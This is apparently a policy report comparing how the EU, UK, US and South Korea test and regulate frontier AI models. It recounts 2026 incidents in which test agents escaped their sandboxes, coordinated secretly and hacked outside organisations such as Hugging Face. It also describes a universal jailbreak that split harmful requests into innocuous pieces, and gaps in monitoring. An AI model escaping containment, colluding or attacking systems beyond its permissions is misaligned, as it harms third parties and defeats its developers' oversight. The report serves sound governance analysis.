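The first hard case concerns the break-ins of summer 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation covers the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, who did not name the companies, said the requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

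Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. If the exemption applies, the AI Office has no power over this kind of accident, which is one of the best arguments for a frontier regulator. The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would explicitly cover a developer's internal use of a model.

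The Commission has some counterarguments. Both companies also sell advanced models in the EU and must assess and reduce the risks of those models, so the Commission can ask about the testing methods and security they use for all their models. A break-in at another company is also hard to see as purely internal research. But a court could well apply the exemption as written, and the EU would then need to amend the Act.

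The Commission has to open formal proceedings before it can fine a model provider, and a request for information doesn't open them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in Europe have complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that enforcement may be slow. The platforms' main duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but it didn't issue the first fine, of €120 million, until December 2025. Christoph argues that the early cases still changed companies' behaviour by showing that the Commission was willing to investigate. Delay is a bigger problem for AI, since a model may be obsolete long before its provider is fined.

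### A regulator inside the EU's executive

The AI Office also promotes the technology it regulates. At the November forum, it reported on its innovation work as well as its enforcement. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, supports both AI adoption and model testing. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a stronger version of this conflict.

The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, and most of the developers it might fine are American. When it wants a trade deal with the United States, it has a reason to postpone a penalty, even if the AI Office's engineers consider the evidence strong.

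A separate agency would be better protected from this pressure but difficult to create. Court rulings going back to 1958 limit how much discretion the EU can delegate to an agency, and decisions about dangerous models involve a lot of discretion. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, it also has lawyers and investigators who have fined large technology companies before, which a new agency would take years to acquire. Companies can challenge the AI Office's fines before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them.

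Judicial review protects companies from excessive enforcement better than it protects the public from weak enforcement. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions when it finds that an AI system breaks the rules or accepts binding commitments from the company. When the office turns down a national authority's request to investigate, it only has to give its reasons to that country's contact point, so the public may never learn about those cases.

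## Can a testing institute work without enforcement powers?

The EU's AI Office can both test a frontier model and fine its developer. In Britain and the United States, government scientists test the models that developers agree to share, but any power to act on the results belongs to someone else. Schwab and colleagues found the same limit on almost every evaluation body they mapped, so most governments that test models have separated testing from enforcement, deliberately or by default.

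### The AI Security Institute

The British institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for having testers inside government: developers did their own safety research but to no common standard, and only governments could run tests that depend on national security secrets. For instance, a tester has to know how to make a nerve agent to judge whether a chatbot's advice on making one would work.

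The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime rather than bias or free speech. In his statement, in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented reducing AI's risks as a condition of the government's plans for growth. Critics noticed the closer ties with defence, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that frontier models themselves have security weaknesses that make them risky for military use.

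Ministers could redirect the institute by announcement because no statute sets out its job. It is a research organisation inside a government department.

The institute is well funded for a body of this kind. Its £240 million budget and more than 100 technical staff would be enough for many regulators. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will get only part of that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has attracted top engineers despite paying less than private companies.

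The institute took longer to get access to models than to get money. Leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park that governments should test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the institute do so. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By May 2026 the government had told Parliament that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. It has also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent that no court would enforce.

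### What the tests have changed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but that number alone doesn't show whether anyone fixed them. The clearest examples of fixes are in accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025.

OpenAI let the British testers try to get around its safeguards against biological misuse. It gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, so they could look for weaknesses in one layer without first defeating all the others. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its engineering or retrain its filters. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after testers found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks many kinds of forbidden answers. The method broke a harmful request into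 pieces that each looked harmless.

These companies chose which fixes to publicise, so the accounts are probably flattering to everyone involved. But the institute's own figures also suggest that safeguards have improved. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from the institute's advice rather than the developers' own work.

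All of these repairs were fairly cheap for the developer. A finding that should delay a profitable release would test voluntary cooperation much more severely, and there may already have been one. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 before launch, including ways to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

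This doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to release them. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a ban on releasing any model with a known weakness would stop all releases. Somebody has to decide which weaknesses are serious enough to delay a release, and in Britain the developer decides. oliritchie points out that the institute can advise a company on reducing a risk but can't make it follow the advice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly found that cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

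### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the institute lost early access to new American models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them until the US government had done its own tests. The White House wanted time to make American systems secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

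The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on October 12, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed the same day that the institute was evaluating the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is short, but developers sometimes release several models in a month, and testing a model after its release can't prevent much.

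Defenders of voluntary testing usually worry that companies would stop trusting the institute if it had powers over them. In September the institute lost access because another government intervened, although the companies apparently still trusted it.

A British law might not have prevented this. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a law covering models sold in Britain would not have applied. A legal duty would have helped more for models on general sale, because a company could reply to an informal request from the White House that British law requires it to submit the model. But the US government could then turn its request into an order, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

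### The American centre and its neighbours

In the months after Britain created its AI Safety Institute, the US government set up its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and it had only a few dozen staff. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it that August. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept the voluntary agreements and told the center to pay more attention to national security and foreign AI systems.

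The institute has found serious flaws despite its small budget. In July 2025 its staff discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on its customers' behalf. An attacker who combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

Some of the centre's work needs no agreement. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. No developer or government can withdraw access to a model that is already public. But such a test comes too late to stop the release, and the tester can't make anyone repair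 copies people have already downloaded.

The centre's position has become less clear since the June 2026 executive order let the National Security Agency decide which models the government's cyber review covers. The centre still has its own agreements with developers. These could matter more for biology and for models that deceive their users, since the order covers neither.

The American centre is also less separate from enforcement than it appears. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which sent the letter that made Anthropic turn off two models. A developer that shares a worrying result with the centre's scientists has to consider who else in the department might read it.

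South Korea has connected its testers to a regulator by law. It opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 at a state-funded electronics research institute. Its Framework Act, in force since January 2026, gives the safety institute a legal basis under the science ministry. The Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce those models' risks and report the results to the ministry, which can investigate and order corrections.

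| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | South Korea's AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2023 | Early 2024, under another name | November 2024 |
| Basis in statute | None | None, though a bill is pending | Framework Act |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Who could act on a finding | No regulator of models; ministers can only ask | Commerce, through export controls | Science ministry |

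A Korean tester who finds a dangerous flaw therefore knows whom to tell, but the ministry's sanctions are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Is it better for testers to have no powers?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's testing institute should have more independence from ministers but should not become a regulator, because regulating would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. OpenAI's prototypes are a good example of what that trust can bring. A company that expects a fine is more likely to respond through lawyers and hand over only what the law requires.

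Speed is another argument for separating testing from enforcement. Sunak could hire testers without an Act of Parliament, while the Labour government has still not published its promised bill on frontier models.

There is also a scientific reason to keep enforcement powers out of a testing institute. If a test result could keep a product off the market, the developer would probably appeal, and testers would have to prefer methods that stand up in court. Many useful tests in this field are still new and uncertain. A research institute can publish a worrying result, admit that it may be wrong and try a different test next month. A regulator that had approved a model would also have a reason not to look hard for faults in it later.

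ControlAI proposes making the British institute an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. It notes that the government had already promised, in its response to an earlier plan for AI, to put the institute on a statutory basis. Enforcement powers would make the institute's findings binding, but would somewhat weaken the informal cooperation that produced many of them.

It is hard to judge from British and American experience how much enforcement powers would hinder a testing institute, since neither country has tried giving its institute any. The EU's AI Office has had the right to demand source code and model weights since August 2026. If it learns as much by demanding access as the British institute does by asking, the case for withholding enforcement powers from testers will look much weaker.

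An AI testing institute could have a legal right of access to models and leave penalties to another body, so the choice is less stark than either group suggests. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can compel companies to hand over evidence but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Manufacturers still work closely with its investigators.

### From a result to a decision

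In Britain, a serious finding currently goes to the developer and to ministers, and the ministers then have to rely on persuasion. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told developers not to release a system whose risks they couldn't adequately control, but a developer that considered its controls adequate could release the system even if he disagreed.

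Three legal duties would give the institute's findings more effect without making it a regulator. Developers would have to give the institute access to their models, including those used only internally, early enough for the results to matter. If a developer didn't fix a serious danger within a set time, the institute would have to refer it to a named regulator. The regulator would then have to reply in writing by a deadline and give its reasons.

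The National Transportation Safety Board can't enforce its recommendations on American air safety, but when it sends one to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. It is sensible to leave the department free to refuse, because it has to weigh the cost of a recommendation and the board doesn't. A similar rule for AI would need a deadline of days rather than months, at least for a model about to be released.

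A duty to refer would make companies somewhat more guarded. Limiting the duty to severe dangers that a developer has had a chance to fix would preserve most of the informal exchange, since developers seem happy to fix ordinary flaws quickly. The duty would also protect the institute from political pressure. The November letter was published only because the prime minister asked for it to be, and another prime minister might not ask.

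The larger problem is that Britain has no regulator to receive such a referral. Under its regulator-led approach, no agency could order a developer to hold back a model that helps people make pathogens. Until Parliament creates a regulator with that power, a minister could be required to answer referrals, but without powers over developers, the minister could only ask the developer again.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. It could help private testing firms grow, set requirements for those that check AI in critical infrastructure, and develop Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. This work would continue through another dispute with Washington. But it would do little about dangerous models before release, because private testers also need the developer's permission to test them.

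### Who checks the testers?

Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. On July 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents with open internet access and some safety filters off had taken sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

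The institute responded well in most respects. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, investigated, and published its findings. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. By October 1 the institute was ready to resume most of the work.

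But the institute largely set the conditions for its own restart and then decided it had met them. Waymo, by comparison, has to convince California's Department of Motor Vehicles before its driverless cars can return to the freeways. The institute did face some outside scrutiny, since ministers reported to Parliament and Anthropic published its own analysis of how its model had behaved. However, Anthropic has an interest in blaming the test, just as the institute has an interest in blaming the model.

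Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and the similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside inspector could have asked about both precautions beforehand without knowing much about frontier models.

Britain has faced this problem before with animal disease laboratories. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, which a government-funded institute shared with a vaccine company, and infected nearby farms. The agriculture department both licensed the site and funded much of the research there. A review by Bill Callaghan, a former head of the Health and Safety Commission, recommended moving the inspections to an independent safety regulator, and the government accepted. The National Cyber Security Centre could similarly approve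 the riskiest AI test setups before they run, though it would then have to inspect a close partner.

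## How can several agencies act together on one incident?

A laboratory test that goes wrong can involve several agencies at once. The police may want evidence of a crime, a cybersecurity agency may want to warn other possible victims, and a privacy regulator may want to know whose data the software reached. These jobs can be split between agencies, but someone has to make sure that each agency knows what the others have found.

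### What each tool can force

Governments have at least eight tools for this, and most of them force very little.

| Tool | What it can force | What it can't force |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | One agency has to answer for the response | Other agencies to use their own powers |
| Duty to consult | A decision has to wait for another agency's view | Anyone to follow that view |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nothing, since courts rarely enforce one | An agency to keep its promise when priorities change |
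| Legal gateway for confidential data | Nothing by itself; it lifts a ban on sharing | An agency to share, unless the law says it must |
| Joint rule | Companies have to meet one set of requirements | Agencies to enforce it in the same way |
| Secondment | Nothing; a borrowed expert brings knowledge | Access to files that the law closes to outsiders |
| Single incident desk | Companies have to report to one place, if a statute says so | Any agency to act on the report |
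| Council that can assign a case | A named agency has to take the case | That agency to be quick or competent |

A lead agency works best when the jobs are easy to separate. In 2016, President Obama put the FBI in charge of investigating major cyberattacks and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. The two agencies can work at the same time, but neither role includes telling a software company how to test its products.

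Memoranda between agencies can last a long time if the agencies already agree. Under one dating from 1971, the Food and Drug Administration has mostly handled the labels of nonprescription drugs and the Federal Trade Commission the advertisements. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum also depends on its members' goodwill. Such agreements are much less useful when both agencies want a case, or when neither does.

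Confidentiality law can stop agencies from sharing information about an incident, and this obstacle is easy to overlook. In Britain, it is a crime for an official to pass on certain information about a company without legal permission, so regulators need a gateway, a provision that lists when they may share it. Most gateways permit sharing but don't require it, so a cautious agency can still refuse. To prevent that, a law on AI incidents would have to require sharing.

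Joint rules are too slow for an incident already under way. In July 2010 Congress told five financial agencies to restrict banks' trading with their own money, and they finished the rule in December 2013. Agencies can issue a joint advisory faster, but it doesn't oblige developers to act. MeriTalk reports that three federal agencies jointly warned on September 8, 2026, that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale.

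A single office for receiving incident reports would at least reduce the paperwork. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Working out which of them apply takes time that a company under attack needs for its response.

### A council that can assign a case

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council has the strongest of these tools. Congress created it in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are the heads of eight financial agencies and an independent insurance expert. If two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, agree, the council can put a large financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, even if the company's usual regulator objects.

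The council has assigned companies to the Federal Reserve in this way four times. It chose AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential two months later and MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018 all four assignments had ended. GE Capital had sold much of its business, which is arguably a success because it made the company less dangerous. MetLife sued and won in 2016, when a judge found that the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into trouble and had ignored the cost of the decision. The council itself released AIG and Prudential.

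The one council member chosen for his knowledge of insurance voted against designating the insurers Prudential and MetLife, but members who mostly knew other parts of finance outvoted him. They may have been right, but a council on AI could similarly outvote a hospital regulator on a question about hospitals.

The council may have achieved more with its gentler power to recommend a rule to a member agency, which must either adopt the rule or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. In August 2012 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a reform of money market funds because she couldn't get enough votes from the other commissioners. The council proposed a formal recommendation that November, and the commission passed its own reform in July 2014 without the council having to finalize the recommendation. The commissioners might have passed a reform anyway, but they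 knew they would have to defend a refusal in public.

The Government Accountability Office criticised the council in 2016 because the council often couldn't make anyone act on a risk it had identified. Even when two members disagree about jurisdiction, the council's opinion doesn't bind them.

A more basic problem is that an AI council would have no suitable agency to send a dangerous model to. The Federal Reserve already had supervisors and legal powers when the Financial Stability Oversight Council sent it a company to supervise, but no federal agency has equivalent powers over AI models. The president's Super Intelligence Force has the same problem.

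### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI had several warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says on-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The managers leading that response hadn't understood that the agents were working together.

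The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intruder, removed it and reported the attack to law enforcement. When the company told the public on July 16, it still didn't know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Each company had part of the evidence without realising it. On July 19 another alert at OpenAI led to a wider investigation, which found Hugging Face login credentials on July 20. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on July 21.

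Accounts conflict over who discovered what. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with finding the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report supports part of each version, since the July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face's evidence was needed to connect those systems to the attack. Hugging Face had certainly noticed its intruder first. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who told Reuters that somebody had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed.

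### Who had the job of dealing with it?

Several public bodies could each handle part of the incident. The FBI could investigate the intrusion, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could help victims and warn others. In 2024 CISA led a four-hour rehearsal of an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry. But by May 2026 it had fewer resources and a smaller role, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA also had no power to order changes at OpenAI.

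California's Office of Emergency Services was set up to receive reports about frontier models, but the law did not require a report of this incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion sensibly spares developers from filing a report each time a model misbehaves in a test, but it should probably end when the test reaches somebody else's computers.

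Outsiders couldn't easily find out which federal officials knew. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the matter, and the office of the National Cyber Director had not replied by publication. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

State attorneys general were the first officials to make public demands. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing consumer protection and privacy laws. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, and to stop evaluations that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. OpenAI could have faced penalties in a later lawsuit for destroying the records, but the request to stop testing was not binding.

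The most detailed outside account came from private researchers. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned repairs. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

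OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account apart from the general terms of the work. METR found that the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that its researchers worried a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

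OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts under these terms, which are good for learning how the agents behaved but poor for establishing whether the company's managers were careless. A public investigator with the legal right to evidence, like the one the United States has for air crashes, could have started with the alert on June 27.

### Why did California sue?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. He sued on November 16, about four months after the attack. His complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told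 the attorney general it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The lawsuit relies on two general laws. One bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls on its tests. The other covers public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that many people share. Lawyers have long used it against things like pollution. It gives a judge wide freedom to order a remedy, but the state has to persuade the judge that risky software testing counts as a public nuisance.

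The fines would be small by OpenAI's standards. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). They could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and a court order to change how the company works. The order is probably the most important part, because it would do much of what a regulator's order would. But a judge has no AI testers and may take years to reach a decision.

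*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the reply of OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that the company has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. He also said that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This is a fair complaint about lawsuits as a form of regulation, because a court order would bind OpenAI and leave its competitors free to run the same tests.

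### July under three designs

With existing regulators alone, the incident would have gone much as it did. More engineers at the FBI or in Bonta's office would speed up the investigation afterwards, but OpenAI would still have no duty to tell them what its staff saw in May and June.

A coordinating desk would help more if developers had to report containment failures inside their own systems. With a 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the July 5 takeover by July 8, three days before the break-in. The desk couldn't have stopped the tests, but it would have had that report on file when Hugging Face reported an intruder the following week. The name of one of OpenAI's servers came up in Hugging Face's investigation, so the desk might have matched the two cases by July 16 instead of July 20. Matching them earlier could have mattered because the agents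 were still attacking OpenAI's own systems and took over a research cluster on July 19.

This version is optimistic. Hugging Face may not have found the server name by July 16. OpenAI's managers might have reported the July 5 takeover as an ordinary software fault, since they hadn't understood what the agents were doing.

The desk could also have helped Hugging Face investigate. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the data because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers instead. The desk could vet defenders in advance and arrange access for them, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack.

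A frontier regulator with the power to order corrections could have done the most good between July 5 and July 7, by keeping the tests paused until someone outside the company had checked the repairs. A 72-hour report would have arrived too late, a day after testing resumed, so the regulator would have needed a standing rule that a developer can't restart testing after a containment failure without permission.

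It could also have required live monitoring of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A competent inspector could have asked in June whether the evaluations were monitored, though one who knew only that OpenAI had monitors might easily have assumed they covered everything.

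An order would have changed less after July 20, because OpenAI voluntarily stopped the evaluations, locked away the model that had led the attack and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. But a regulator, rather than OpenAI, would have decided when it was safe to resume, and could have applied the same rule to developers that hadn't yet had an accident.

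| | Existing regulators only | Coordinating desk | Frontier regulator that can order corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings before July 8 | Stay inside OpenAI | Reach the desk, if the duty covers internal failures | Could keep the tests switched off |
| First detection of the break-in | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, unless required monitoring catches the agents earlier |
| Linking the two companies' cases | July 20 | Perhaps July 16 | Perhaps July 16, if victims report to it too |
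| Criminal investigation | FBI | FBI | FBI |
| Getting OpenAI's records | Separate subpoenas and lawsuits | One report, shared where the law allows | A legal demand, with penalties for refusing |
| Restarting the tests | OpenAI decides | OpenAI decides | The regulator decides |

Congress's quickest response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI already had that ability in July and used it once it understood what was happening. The bill was not aimed at the problem OpenAI did have, which was that nobody put the warnings together in time.

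### A discovery that had somewhere to go

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

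The National Security Agency (NSA) was the obvious government agency to receive this news, because it has employed mathematicians to make and break codes for decades. On December 2, three days before the public heard about the discovery, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also received a briefing from the United States and confirmed that the findings were new and valid.

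The presence of an expert agency explains only part of the difference from July. Anthropic and OpenAI knew what they had found, and reporting it made them look responsible. The remedy was also unusually clear, since replacement standards existed and both companies were already planning to adopt them. In July, OpenAI didn't at first understand what its agents had done, and a report would have exposed its own mistakes. An expert agency doesn't help much if a company doesn't know it has something to report or would prefer not to report it.

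The NSA may want to use a secret weakness itself, as it may with the new models it assesses. The *New York Times* reported in early December that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

Banks and hospitals use the same kinds of cryptography, but the NSA can't order them to replace it. Their own regulators would have to do that, and the regulators can't tell which systems should come first unless they know which algorithms are weak. The companies have set an example by bringing forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.
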